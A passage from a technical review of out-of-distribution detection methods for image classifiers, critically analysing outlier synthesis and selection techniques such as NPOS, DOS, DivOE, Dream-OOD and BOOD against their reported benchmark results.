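The first candidate lies among the ID vectors, and the filter removes it. But the filter only compares candidates with each other and sets no minimum k-NN distance. If the second candidate had been (1.4, 0.4), with a k-NN distance of 0.61, NPOS would have kept (0.6, 0.5) and trained the network to treat the middle of the class as out-of-distribution.

### What the rejection-sampling argument guarantees

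Tao and colleagues derive NPOS from rejection sampling, which draws samples from a simple distribution and discards those that fail a test. Let $\hat p$ be an estimate of the ID density, formed by averaging small Gaussians centered on each ID vector. The ideal procedure picks an ID vector at random, adds noise from the same Gaussian and accepts the result $v$ if $\hat p(v) < \beta$. The first two steps draw a sample from $\hat p$, so the accepted vectors are exact samples from the part of $\hat p$ with density below $\beta$. The parts above and below $\beta$ don't overlap, so the best possible classifier between them has its boundary at $\hat p = \beta$.

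This guarantee concerns an estimate of the ID density. It doesn't imply that real OOD inputs fall in the low-density part, or that the estimate is accurate in hundreds of dimensions. The algorithm also departs from the ideal procedure by starting only from boundary points, replacing $\hat p$ with the k-NN distance, and keeping the farthest candidate instead of applying a threshold. The loss treats all ID vectors as familiar, including those in the low-density part.

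Tao and colleagues say they start from boundary points for efficiency, since the ideal procedure would reject most draws. However, if $\beta$ cuts off 5% of $\hat p$, the ideal procedure would accept one draw in 20, whereas NPOS with $p = 1{,}000$ keeps one candidate in 1,000. The changes mainly make the outliers more extreme.

How extreme the outliers are depends on the noise, whose typical length in $d$ dimensions is $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. For the CIFAR-10 network, with 512 dimensions and $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, this is about 7.2, while two points on the unit hypersphere are never more than 2 apart. If NPOS adds the noise to normalised vectors, the outliers are far from the edge of a class. The paper's formula adds the noise to unnormalised vectors, but the paper does not report their lengths, so we can't tell how close the outliers are to the boundary.

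### Fine-tuning CLIP

The main experiments start from CLIP, a model pre-trained to match images with their captions. Tao and colleagues fine-tuned the last two blocks of its image encoder and used CLIP's text embeddings of the class names as fixed prototypes. The ID data were ImageNet-1k, with 1,000 classes, or ImageNet-100, a random 100 of them. The OOD test sets contained plants, textures and two collections of scenes. No method in the comparison used auxiliary outliers:

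| Method | ImageNet-100, FPR95 | ImageNet-100, accuracy | ImageNet-1k, FPR95 | ImageNet-1k, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 41.87% | 94.64% | 67.31% | 79.64% |
| k-NN distance | 17.91% | 94.64% | 42.19% | 79.64% |
| VOS | 19.16% | 94.14% | 43.24% | 79.64% |
| VOS with the NPOS class loss | 15.08% | 94.38% | 41.32% | 79.58% |
| NPOS | 5.76% | 94.76% | 37.93% | 79.42% |

The paper highlights a 36-point improvement over softmax confidence on ImageNet-100. The table's fourth row is a better comparison, because that method differs from NPOS only in how it synthesises outliers. (Tao and colleagues call it VOS+, but it is not the VOS+ of Kumar and colleagues.) NPOS leads it by 9.3 points. But NPOS averaged 7.43 ± 0.8% over five training runs, so the 5.76% in the table comes from an unusually good run, and the true lead is probably nearer 8 points.

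On ImageNet-1k the lead is 3.4 points, and the AUROC values are nearly equal (91.22% and 91.19%). NPOS was better on plants and textures but about 7 points worse on both scene datasets.

The class loss matters as much as the synthesis. When Tao and colleagues trained NPOS with ordinary cross-entropy, its FPR95 on ImageNet-100 rose to 17.94%, only slightly better than VOS. The outliers also contribute a great deal in this setting. Adding them from epoch 10 of 20 gave an FPR95 of 5.76%, while starting at epoch 20, which presumably means never adding them, gave 32.68%.

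### Training from scratch

Tao and colleagues also trained networks without CLIP, for 500 epochs. Their tables omit CIDER and KNN+, the version of the k-NN detector that Sun and colleagues trained with a contrastive loss. Both use no outliers, and their papers report results for the same network types, test sets and number of epochs:

| Method | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, AUROC |
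|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOS | 27.88% | 94.10% | 68.18% | 78.95% |
| KNN+ | 11.07% | 97.93% | 60.22% | 86.14% |
| CIDER | – | – | 40.85% | 89.34% |
| NPOS | 10.16% | 95.22% | 40.77% | 89.12% |

NPOS does much better than VOS, but on CIFAR-10 it is less than a point better than KNN+ in FPR95 and 2.7 points worse in AUROC. On CIFAR-100 it matches CIDER. Most of its advantage over VOS in these experiments may therefore come from better features. The outliers could still be useful, because NPOS has no dispersion loss, and CIDER without its dispersion loss had an AUROC of only 85.67%. Outliers and dispersion may be two ways of getting about the same improvement.

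Tao and colleagues' CIFAR-100 table gives VOS an FPR95 of 29.95% on Places365 and NPOS 80.41%, but it probably swaps the Places365 and LSUN values for VOS and several other baselines. It lists the energy score's FPR95 as 44.15% on Places365 and 81.85% on LSUN, whereas Ming, Sun and colleagues found 81.41% and 59.77%. A swap would not affect the averages.

*Enhancing OOD Detection Using Latent Diffusion* (2024) argues that training with VOS or NPOS may reduce accuracy on familiar images. Compared with cross-entropy training, NPOS slightly lowers accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 94.21% to 93.86%, and slightly raises it on CIFAR-100, from 73.12% to 73.78%. The objection has some support when NPOS is compared with other contrastive methods, because KNN+ and CIDER do better without outliers, at 95.07% and 76.05%.

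### How sensitive NPOS is to its settings

Tao and colleagues report that NPOS is insensitive to $k$ between 100 and 500, to moderate noise variances and to the number of boundary points. For the last of these, their own results on ImageNet-100 disagree:

| Boundary points per class | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 | 350 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR95 | 10.63% | 9.94% | 8.52% | 7.41% | 6.12% | 8.77% | 7.43% |

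The difference between 100 and 300 points is more than five times the standard deviation over repeated runs. The number of candidates matters even more. FPR95 was 19.26% (worse than VOS) with 600 candidates per boundary point, 5.76% with 1,000 and 10.59% with 1,400. The reason is unclear, since in 512 dimensions the longest of 1,000 noise vectors is less than half a percent longer than the longest of 600. These tests used the same OOD images as the main results, and the paper mentions no separate validation data, so the choice of settings probably makes NPOS look better than it is.

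FPR95 also rose when the noise variance was very large. Tao and colleagues suggest that the outliers then overlap with the ID data. It is more likely that the outliers became too easy to distinguish from the ID data to be useful, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions, more noise almost always moves a vector away from the data.

NPOS reports a best temperature of 8 for CLIP, compared with 0.1 for training from scratch. Dividing the logits by 8, as in the formula, would make the probabilities for 100 classes almost uniform, so the 8 is probably a multiplier, close to the equivalent multiplier for 0.1, which is $1/0.1 = 10$.

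### Outliers inside the training data

*OVOR* (Huang, Chen and Hsu, 2024) used NPOS for class-incremental learning, in which a model learns groups of classes, or tasks, one after another. In this version, the model can't keep images from earlier tasks. Each task has its own part of the classification layer, and because the parts never train together, one may give a high score to an image from another task. Virtual outliers should reduce this confusion by training each part to give high scores only near its own task's data.

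For each task, Huang and colleagues first train the model as usual. They then freeze the features, generate outliers with NPOS and train the classification layer with the two-margin energy loss of Liu and colleagues. With the original squared penalties, the outliers raised accuracy only from 73.34% to 73.75% on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes, split into ten tasks.

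Huang and colleagues attribute this to outliers that lie within the training data. The classification layer gives such an outlier a very low energy, far from the margin of −3 that the loss demands, and squaring that distance lets a few bad outliers dominate the training. Their remedy is the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones:

$$L_\delta(a) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}a^2 & \text{if } |a| \le \delta \\ \delta\,(|a| - \tfrac{1}{2}\delta) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

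With $\delta = 1$, an outlier with energy −24, which is 21 below the margin, has a loss of 20.5 instead of 441 and a gradient of 1 instead of 42. That gradient is no larger than that of an outlier 1 below the margin. The bad outliers remain in the training set but lose most of their influence. Accuracy rose to 75.61 ± 0.45%.

The improvement fits the explanation, but Huang and colleagues did not count how many outliers fell inside the data. Their version of NPOS is also less selective than the original. It pools 120,000 candidates per task on ImageNet-R and keeps the 3,200 farthest, about one in 38, so it is more likely to keep bad outliers. Starting from 15 boundary points per class instead of 10 lowered accuracy to 74.46%, perhaps because the additional points lie deeper inside the data.

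Huang and colleagues tested four incremental-learning methods on four datasets, and the outliers raised average accuracy in every case when used with the Huber loss. For their own method, the gain was 5.9 points on CUB-200 (bird photographs) and 1.1 points on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-A (difficult photographs), but the standard deviation on ImageNet-A was over 4.

The original NPOS is partly protected against this failure because its logistic loss grows only linearly for an outlier on the wrong side, and the gradient with respect to $\phi$ never exceeds 1. The extreme sensitivity to bad outliers came from combining NPOS with a squared loss, and the Huber loss restores a limit on the gradient.

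## Closeness against diversity (DOS and DivOE, 2023–2024)

POEM and NTOM rank the images in a pool by a single number, so the top images can all resemble one another. CIFAR-100 has classes for wolves and foxes but none for dogs, so with CIFAR-100 as ID data, dogs could fill much of the selection. The detector would then learn to tell dogs from wolves but might still accept brick walls or house numbers as ID. POEM's posterior draws change the ranking from one epoch to the next, but they don't make the selection within an epoch more diverse.

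Two methods from 2023 are meant to widen the range of outliers. DOS (Diverse Outlier Sampling) selects hard outliers from many different groups of pool images. DivOE is based on the assumption that the pool has too few outliers near the boundary, so it alters the pixels of real outliers to make them harder.

### How uneven greedy selection is

*DOS* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) tested greedy selection on a pool of 300,000 random web images, with CIFAR-100 as ID data. It used k-means to divide the pool into six clusters of images with similar feature vectors. Greedy selection took images from all six clusters, but nearly twice as many from one as from another.

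They then compared two other selections of equal size, one from a single cluster and one spread evenly over all six. Training on the even selection gave a much lower FPR95. Outliers from one cluster are evidently not enough, but greedy selection is far less concentrated than the single-cluster selection tested here.

### One outlier from each cluster

DOS selects outliers afresh for every training batch:

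1. It takes a batch of 64 ID images and a larger batch of random candidates from the pool.
2. It computes each candidate's feature vector, divides the vector by its length and groups the candidates into 64 clusters with k-means.
3. From each cluster it picks the candidate to which the current network gives the lowest outlier probability.
4. The network trains on the 64 ID images and the 64 selected outliers. Like NTOM's network, it has $K+1$ outputs, and the loss for an outlier is $-\log p(K+1 \mid x)$.

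Suppose a batch needs two outliers, and the candidates are three dog images with outlier probabilities of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40 and two brick wall images with 0.80 and 0.90. Greedy selection takes the dogs at 0.30 and 0.35. If the clustering separates dogs from walls, DOS takes the dog at 0.30 and the wall at 0.80. The wall has a loss of 0.22, compared with 1.05 for the dog at 0.35, so DOS gets wider coverage but less training signal.

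Dividing by the length matters because k-means groups vectors by distance. The vectors (3, 0) and (1, 0) point in the same direction but are 2 apart, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) are only 1.41 apart. After the division, the first two vectors are identical. Jiang and colleagues found in their experiments that normalised features worked better than raw features or softmax probabilities.

They define the diversity of a selection $S$ of $m$ outliers as the average distance from each one to its nearest neighbour in the selection:

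$$\delta(S) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{x_i \in S}\, \min_{j \ne i}\, d(x_i, x_j)$$

Clustering prevents the network from training on many images from the middle of the same cluster. It doesn't guarantee a high value, though, because the hardest images of two neighbouring clusters may lie side by side on the border between the clusters.

### DOS compared with greedy selection and POEM

Jiang and colleagues used two pools with CIFAR-100, the web images and the reduced ImageNet. They also used ten ImageNet classes as ID data and the other 990 as the pool. The table gives the average FPR95:

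| Selection | Loss | CIFAR-100, web images | CIFAR-100, reduced ImageNet | Ten ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $K+1$ outputs | 39.9% | 7.6% | 28.5% |
| Greedy (NTOM) | $K+1$ outputs | 50.2% | 8.0% | 52.6% |
| DOS | $K+1$ outputs | 24.4% | 3.2% | 20.7% |
| Random | energy | 37.7% | 9.4% | 36.5% |
| POEM | energy | 55.7% | 6.9% | – |

The first three rows use the same loss, so they isolate the effect of selection. DOS has the lowest FPR95 in all three settings, by margins well above its standard deviations over three runs (1.36, 0.15 and 0.77 points). Greedy selection does worse than random selection in all three. On ImageNet, ID images hidden in the pool are unlikely to explain this, because the pool consists of other classes.

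The comparison with POEM is much weaker evidence. With the web images, POEM's classification accuracy fell to 63.4%, compared with 75.5% for DOS and 68.7% for the energy loss with random outliers. Something probably went wrong in POEM's training. Jiang and colleagues ran all methods with their default settings, and POEM's variances may have needed tuning. With the reduced ImageNet, POEM trained normally and DOS led it by 3.7 points, but the two methods used different losses.

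Jiang and colleagues also combined DOS with the energy loss, but only for the web images. This combination had an FPR95 of 29.4%, against 37.7% for random selection. Greedy selection with the energy loss had an FPR95 of 84.7% and an AUROC of 52.4%, barely above chance.

(POEM's 6.9% is also far below the 15.14% that Ming and colleagues reported for the same ID dataset and a pool of the same kind. Jiang and colleagues cropped the black borders from one of the test sets, which may account for part of the difference.)

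These results show that a selection should be both hard and varied, but not how much each property contributes. Measuring this would require a version of DOS that picks a random image from each cluster instead of the hardest, which the paper doesn't include. Detection got worse with fewer clusters, which supports selecting for variety.

The clustering method also strongly affects the results. On ImageNet, FPR95 was 20.7% with k-means and 24.1% with the closely related spherical k-means. It was 38.4% with agglomerative clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar groups, and 48.2% with only the seeding step of k-means++, which picks starting centres far apart from each other. The improvement therefore depends on how the method divides the candidates, not just on spreading the outliers out.

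DOS needed less data than greedy selection. With a quarter of the ImageNet pool, its FPR95 rose only to 22.0%, while NTOM's rose to 66.2%. DOS also reached good performance after fewer epochs than random or greedy selection. Clustering took 12% of the training time on CIFAR-100 with the web images, but for the ImageNet classes it took 4.5 seconds per batch, about a hundred times as long as on CIFAR-100.

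### Altering outliers in pixel space

DOS can select only outliers already in the pool. *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation*, by Zhu, Yu and colleagues, considers pools that lack outliers near the boundary. Its method, DivOE, alters a fraction $r$ of the auxiliary outliers in each batch and leaves the rest unchanged.

It starts from the outlier-exposure loss:

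$$\ell_{\text{OE}}(x) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x)$$

(The main text of the paper omits the logarithm, which would make the loss a constant, but the appendix has the correct form.) A high loss means that the classifier treats the outlier as familiar. DivOE changes the pixels to raise this loss, using projected gradient steps:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell_{\text{OE}}(x^{(t)})\big)\Big)$$

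The gradient determines whether DivOE raises or lowers each pixel value, and the sign function makes every change the same size, $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ then limits each pixel's total change to $\epsilon$. The default settings are five steps, $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $r = 0.5$.

For example, suppose a pixel starts at 0.40 and every step with $\alpha = 0.02$ pushes it up. The first two steps move it to 0.42 and then 0.44. The third would take it to 0.46, but the projection stops it at 0.45, where it stays. If the three class probabilities change as a result from (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) to (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), the loss rises from 1.11 to 2.03. The network then trains on the altered image to reduce the loss.

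DivOE uses only the sign of the gradient, which matters for outliers that are too easy. The gradient for these images is close to zero, but DivOE still moves them by a full step.

DivOE adds noise to an image's pixels and doesn't sample anything in feature space, despite the word "extrapolation" in the paper's title. The feature vector changes only because the network processes a different image.

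DivOE uses the same procedure as a standard adversarial attack. An attack usually starts from an ID image and makes a change too small for people to notice, so that the classifier chooses the wrong class. DivOE instead starts from an image that belongs to none of the classes and changes it to make the classifier more confident in any of them. It then trains the network to have low confidence on the changed image. The change may be visible, as long as the image still doesn't belong to a training class.

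ATOM had already altered outliers in a similar way to resist attacks. DivOE applies much the same idea to detection on unaltered images.

### Is it the direction that helps?

Altering images also adds variety, so DivOE's improvement need not come from moving outliers towards the boundary. Zhu and colleagues replaced the gradient steps with several alternatives. All networks were WideResNets that had already learned the ID classes and then trained for ten more epochs with outliers from Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet:

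| Change to the outliers | CIFAR-10, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| None (outlier exposure) | 13.76% | 27.67% |
| Steps that make them easier | 13.20% | 27.36% |
| Random noise | 13.19% | 26.16% |
| Blending (mixup) | 12.87% | 25.70% |
| Steps that make them harder (DivOE) | 11.66% | 24.80% |

The second and last rows are nearly a direct test of closeness, because they use the same method and differ only in whether it makes outliers harder or easier. FPR95 was lower with harder outliers, by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.6 on CIFAR-100.

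Random noise alone provides about a quarter of DivOE's improvement on CIFAR-10 and half of it on CIFAR-100, and blending provides more. DiverseMix, which Yao and colleagues developed alongside their theorem on diversity, is also based on blending. *Retrieval-Augmented Prompt for OOD Detection* (2025) describes it as applying mixup to the auxiliary outliers to make them more diverse.

DivOE's performance also depends on which score it optimises. It can, for example, raise an outlier's softmax confidence or lower its energy. Zhu and colleagues found that optimising any of the scores they tried worked better than plain outlier exposure, though by different amounts, and they recommend softmax confidence.

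### How many outliers to alter, and how strongly

The harm from altering every outlier depends on the strength of the alterations. The table gives the FPR95 for different combinations of $\epsilon$ and $r$. Plain outlier exposure scored 13.62% on CIFAR-10 and 27.29% on CIFAR-100 in these tests:

| $\epsilon$ | CIFAR-10, $r=0.1$ | CIFAR-10, $r=0.5$ | CIFAR-10, $r=1$ | CIFAR-100, $r=0.1$ | CIFAR-100, $r=0.5$ | CIFAR-100, $r=1$ |
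|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 13.40% | 12.90% | 12.14% | 24.94% | 25.59% | 24.98% |
| 0.01 | 12.93% | 12.26% | 11.58% | 24.57% | 29.06% | 30.52% |
| 0.05 | 11.76% | 11.69% | 22.05% | 23.54% | 24.29% | 43.21% |
| 0.125 | 12.42% | 12.05% | 25.66% | 24.77% | 24.94% | 49.69% |

With the weakest alterations, changing the whole batch helped on both datasets. On CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 0.01$, it worked better than changing half of it. The failure appeared only with stronger alterations.

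On CIFAR-100 at $\epsilon = 0.05$, FPR95 on LSUN-crop rose from 4.8% with plain outlier exposure to 12.5% when half of the batch was altered and 61.0% when every outlier was altered ($r=1$). Zhu and colleagues blame the worse results at $r=1$ on a loss of diversity. Another possible cause is that the network then trains on no clean outliers, while every test image is clean, so it may partly learn to recognise the noise. DivOE's better average comes mainly from a set of texture images, where FPR95 fell from 54.3% to 33.6%.

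The loss function complicates the comparison further. As the paper writes it, the outlier part of the loss is

$$\lambda\left(\frac{1}{(1-r)n}\sum_{\text{unaltered}} \ell_{\text{OE}}(x) \;+\; \frac{1}{rn}\sum_{\text{altered}} \ell_{\text{OE}}(x)\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of outliers in the batch. Each group has its own average, so the altered group counts as much as the unaltered one whatever its size. With 128 outliers and $r=0.1$, an altered image has about nine times the weight of an unaltered one. This could explain why altering a tenth of the batch works so well. At $r=1$ only one of the two terms remains, which halves the total weight of the outliers, so the poor results there may not be due to the alterations alone.

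Zhu and colleagues also report that a large $\epsilon$ can cancel the gain, perhaps because the noise destroys the content of the image. But most of the gain remains at $\epsilon=0.125$ and $r=0.5$. They recommend an $\epsilon$ between 0.05 and 0.1.

### What DivOE adds to other methods

DivOE changes the outliers after selection, so it works with any method that trains on real ones. Zhu and colleagues added it to six. OECC is a variant of outlier exposure that also controls the classifier's confidence on ID data, and DOE changes the network's weights:

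| Method | CIFAR-10, alone | CIFAR-10, with DivOE | CIFAR-100, alone | CIFAR-100, with DivOE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 13.76% | 11.66% | 27.67% | 24.80% |
| Energy loss | 18.15% | 16.03% | 27.86% | 24.71% |
| NTOM | 17.76% | 15.30% | 27.58% | 25.97% |
| POEM | 17.81% | 15.22% | 26.50% | 25.05% |
| OECC | 17.65% | 14.18% | 28.51% | 26.13% |
| DOE | 7.39% | 6.51% | 30.69% | 20.26% |

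DivOE lowered FPR95 in every case and hardly changed classification accuracy. It improved POEM by 2.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 on CIFAR-100. But when both methods use DivOE, POEM is only 0.8 points better than random outliers with the energy loss on CIFAR-10, and slightly worse on CIFAR-100. Once DivOE alters half of the outliers, selecting them carefully makes little further difference in this set-up.

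NTOM uses the energy loss here. This combination failed in the experiments of Jiang and colleagues, but here it did as well as random outliers. Briefly fine-tuning a trained classifier may work better with this combination than training from scratch, but the outlier pools also differ, so the cause is uncertain.

Zhu and colleagues tested DivOE on CIFAR-100 with different numbers of outliers. Its advantage over outlier exposure grew as the pool shrank, from 0.5 points with 50,000 outliers to 0.8 with 5,000 and 1.7 with 1,000. This trend would be expected if missing boundary cases were the main problem, but adding real images helped much more. Increasing their number from 1,000 to 50,000 lowered the FPR95 of plain outlier exposure from 38.4% to 26.7%.

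Another of their experiments supports combining near and far outliers. They always used the 40,000 pool images farthest from the boundary, by POEM's boundary score, and added 10,000 from one of five ranges of closeness. Detection was best when they added the nearest 10,000.

### Measuring "informative" and "diversified"

Zhu and colleagues describe NTOM's outliers as "informative" and DivOE's as "diversified". They measure both properties by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two sets of examples. A function $\varphi$ maps each example to a vector, and MMD is the distance between the average vectors of the two sets:

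$$\text{MMD}(P,Q) = \big\lVert\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[\varphi(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}[\varphi(y)] \,\big\rVert$$

The DivOE paper measures how "informative" the selected or altered outliers are by comparing them with the original pool. DivOE scored 0.053 on CIFAR-100 and 0.118 on CIFAR-10, while the highest scores were 0.088 and 0.285. To measure how "diversified" the new outliers are, the paper splits them into two halves and compares the halves with each other. DivOE scored 0.113 and 0.304 on this measure, and no other method exceeded 0.069.

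Neither measure fits its name well. The first increases when outliers move away from the original pool in any direction, including away from the ID data. The second should be near zero for two random halves of any large set, no matter how varied the set is.

DivOE's value may be high only because the method alters half of its outliers. If the two halves are the altered and unaltered images, the "diversified" value should be twice the "informative" one, because mixing in unaltered images halves the distance from the original pool. The actual ratios are 2.1 and 2.6. The paper doesn't explain how it splits the outliers, so this is a guess, but the numbers don't establish that DivOE's outliers cover more kinds of unfamiliar input.

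### Changing the weights instead of the images

*Out-of-distribution Detection with Implicit Outlier Transformation* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2023) produces the effect of new outliers by changing the network's weights. If a layer multiplies its input $z$ by a weight matrix $W$, replacing $W$ with $W(I+\alpha A)$ has the same effect as changing the input to $(I+\alpha A)z$. The method, DOE (Distributional-agnostic Outlier Exposure), searches for a small weight change that makes the network handle the current outliers especially badly. It computes the outlier loss with the changed weights and uses the gradient to update the original ones. On CIFAR-100, DOE lowered FPR95 from 45.68% with outlier exposure to 25.38%. Random weight changes, which need no search, lowered it to 32.78%, nearly two thirds of the full improvement.

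Adversarial training on the outliers' pixels scored 45.24% in the same comparison, only slightly better than outlier exposure. This seems to conflict with DivOE's results, unless Wang and colleagues altered every outlier. Altering every outlier at the default strength also did badly in DivOE's own tests. DOE did less well when Zhu and colleagues tested it. It was much better than outlier exposure on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 its FPR95 was 3 points higher and its classification accuracy 4 points lower.

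### Later work on the choice of outliers

A clean test of closeness against diversity would change one and hold the other constant. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) approximates this with a benchmark that takes auxiliary outliers from either near-OOD or far-OOD datasets and, to prevent leakage, tests on the other group. Switching from far to near outliers also changes the test data and often reduces the number of outliers, so the benchmark can't isolate the effect of closeness.

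*Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that detectors can learn superficial differences between datasets, such as image style, instead of differences in content, because auxiliary outliers usually come from a different dataset than the ID images. Selecting more varied images from the same pool wouldn't prevent this.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that outlier exposure improved detection on most benchmarks with new classes but lowered classification accuracy by over 10% on familiar classes whose appearance had changed. The paper's explanation is that training makes the network unsure about a large set of inputs. Outliers closer to the ID data might make this worse, since they are more likely to resemble unusual examples of the training classes, but the experiment used ordinary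 outlier exposure and doesn't test that.

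## From boundary features to generated images (2023–2025)

A virtual outlier in VOS or NPOS is a feature vector, so it enters the network after most of the layers, and the gradient of its loss reaches only the last ones, such as the classification layer and the small network $\phi$. It affects the earlier layers, which determine an image's features, only indirectly, by changing the last layers that the loss on ID images also passes through. An outlier image passes through the whole network, so its loss trains every layer.

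People also can't look at a feature vector and tell whether it represents a hen, as they can with a picture, so several groups turned sampled features back into pictures. They replaced the GANs used in 2018 with diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in small steps until a picture remains. In a text-to-image model such as Stable Diffusion, an embedding of the prompt (a list of vectors) guides every step.

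### Dream-OOD

Nobody can write a prompt for an outlier without knowing what it looks like. Du, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dream the Impossible*, avoided this problem by replacing the class name in the prompt with a sampled vector. Their method, Dream-OOD, works as follows:

1. It trains an image encoder whose feature vectors align with Stable Diffusion's embeddings of the class names. The loss is much like the class loss of NPOS, with these embeddings as fixed prototypes.
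2. It samples outliers in this text-aligned space with the procedure of NPOS.
3. It rescales each new vector to match the length of a name embedding and puts it into the prompt "A high-quality photo of a …".
4. Stable Diffusion turns the prompt into a picture. Dream-OOD makes 1,000 pictures per class, or 100,000 for 100 classes.
5. A classifier trains on the ID images and the generated outliers with the logistic energy loss of VOS.

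With 768 coordinates and the preferred variance of 0.03, the noise has a typical length of about 4.8, compared with 1 for a normalised ID feature. If the code follows the paper's formula, the new vector points about 78° away from the feature it started from. The vector certainly has a low likelihood, but Du and colleagues' claim that it lies near the ID boundary is doubtful. They did find that a variance of 0.2 produced images too far from the ID data to be useful.

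All methods in their comparison used a ResNet-34. The OOD test sets for ImageNet-100 were plants, textures and two collections of scenes:

| Method | Outliers | ImageNet-100, FPR95 | ImageNet-100, AUROC | CIFAR-100, FPR95 | CIFAR-100, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | none | 48.68% | 89.46% | 80.19% | 77.07% |
| ReAct | none | 41.17% | 91.64% | 77.46% | 78.86% |
| VOS | features | 49.02% | 90.03% | 73.98% | 79.48% |
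| NPOS | features | 44.00% | 89.04% | 46.68% | 85.90% |
| Dream-OOD | images | 38.76% | 92.02% | 40.31% | 90.15% |

NPOS did far better on ImageNet-100 in its own paper, where it started from CLIP. Dream-OOD had the best averages, and classification accuracy fell by only 0.1 points on each dataset. But on ImageNet-100 it was only 2.4 points better than ReAct, which adjusts the activations of a trained network and needs no outliers.

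Generated images did worse than synthesized features on some test sets. With ImageNet-100 as ID data, NPOS, which synthesizes features, had an FPR95 of 8.98% on textures, while Dream-OOD, which generates images, had 53.99%. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, NPOS had 11.14% on house numbers and Dream-OOD had 58.75%.

Du and colleagues also generated images in simpler ways. On CIFAR-100, adding noise to the class-name embeddings gave an FPR95 of 45.33%, and averaging the embeddings of two class names gave 43.36%. Prompting with the names of 900 other ImageNet classes was worst, at 49.89%. Sampling from the image features lowered FPR95 by only 3 points compared with averaging.

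Training on 300,000 real web images instead gave an FPR95 of 54.32% and an AUROC of 91.34%, so Dream-OOD had a better FPR95 but a slightly worse AUROC. The real-image baseline may be weak, since Jiang and colleagues reported an FPR95 of 39.9% with random outliers from an equally large pool of web images, though under different test conditions.

### BOOD: pushing a feature over a class boundary

Liao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BOOD*, object that low-likelihood regions need not lie near the boundaries between classes, where they expect the most useful outliers. BOOD (Boundary-based Out-Of-Distribution data generation) keeps the text-aligned space and the diffusion model but chooses the vectors differently:

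1. For each ID feature vector $z$ of class $y$, it takes signed gradient steps that raise the classification loss:

$$z \leftarrow z + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_z\, \ell(f(z), y)\big)$$

BOOD changes the feature vector in steps and counts how many it takes for the predicted class to change, up to a maximum of 100. DivOE uses the same kind of step on pixels.

2. It keeps the 5% of features that need the fewest steps.
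3. It pushes each of these until the prediction changes, then continues for $c$ more steps.
4. Stable Diffusion decodes the resulting vectors into 100,000 pictures, and the classifier trains on them as in Dream-OOD.

For example, suppose the names of classes A and B have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an image of class A has the feature vector (0.72, 0.67). With $\alpha = 0.015$, each step lowers the first coordinate by 0.015 and raises the second by the same amount. After one step the vector is (0.705, 0.685), which is still closer to A. After two steps it is (0.69, 0.70), and the prediction changes to B. With $c = 2$, BOOD takes two more steps and decodes the vector (0.66, 0.73).

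Liao and colleagues tried values of $c$ from 0 to 5 and found that 2 worked best. They chose a step size of $\alpha = 0.015$ because small steps let them measure the distance to the boundary more finely and follow its direction more accurately. But a change of 0.015 in each of 768 coordinates has a length of 0.42, which is large for a vector of length 1. The paper normalises the features in the training loss but doesn't say whether they are still normalised when the steps begin.

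The two main results differ greatly. On ImageNet-100, BOOD had an FPR95 of 35.37% and an AUROC of 92.44%, an improvement on Dream-OOD of 3.4 and 0.4 points. On CIFAR-100, FPR95 fell from 40.31% to 10.67 ± 0.95%, and AUROC rose from 90.15% to 97.42%. The FPR95 values for the CIFAR-100 test sets were:

| Test set | NPOS | Dream-OOD | BOOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 11.14% | 58.75% | 5.42% |
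| Textures | 35.20% | 46.60% | 5.1% |
| LSUN | 56.27% | 24.25% | 2.06% |
| iSUN | 51.72% | 1.10% | 0.22% |
| Places365 | 79.08% | 70.85% | 40.55% |

iSUN and Places365 both contain photographs of scenes, yet BOOD accepts almost none of the first and two fifths of the second. Content alone is unlikely to explain such a gap. Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2024), in *Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that methods with synthetic outliers are biased towards low-level image statistics, though suitable data augmentation reduces the problem. CIFAR images measure 32 × 32 pixels and Stable Diffusion normally makes pictures of 512 × 512, so shrinking the pictures could leave traces that a network learns to recognise. If some test sets have similar traces, part of BOOD's gain on CIFAR-100 may have little to do with class boundaries.

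On two near-OOD test sets for ImageNet-100, BOOD improved only modestly on Dream-OOD. BOOD's average FPR95 was 64.93%, compared with 67.19% for Dream-OOD, and its average AUROC was 85.32%, compared with 82.14%.

### Does crossing a class boundary leave the known classes?

A change in prediction from A to B only replaces one known class with another. Whether the vector is an outlier depends on where the real members of B lie. In the example, (0.66, 0.73) has a cosine of 0.74 with the name of class B. The vector lies in an empty gap between the classes if all real members of B have cosines above 0.9, but it is just an untypical B if some have cosines around 0.74. Further steps don't solve the problem, because the easiest way to keep raising the loss for A is to move towards B.

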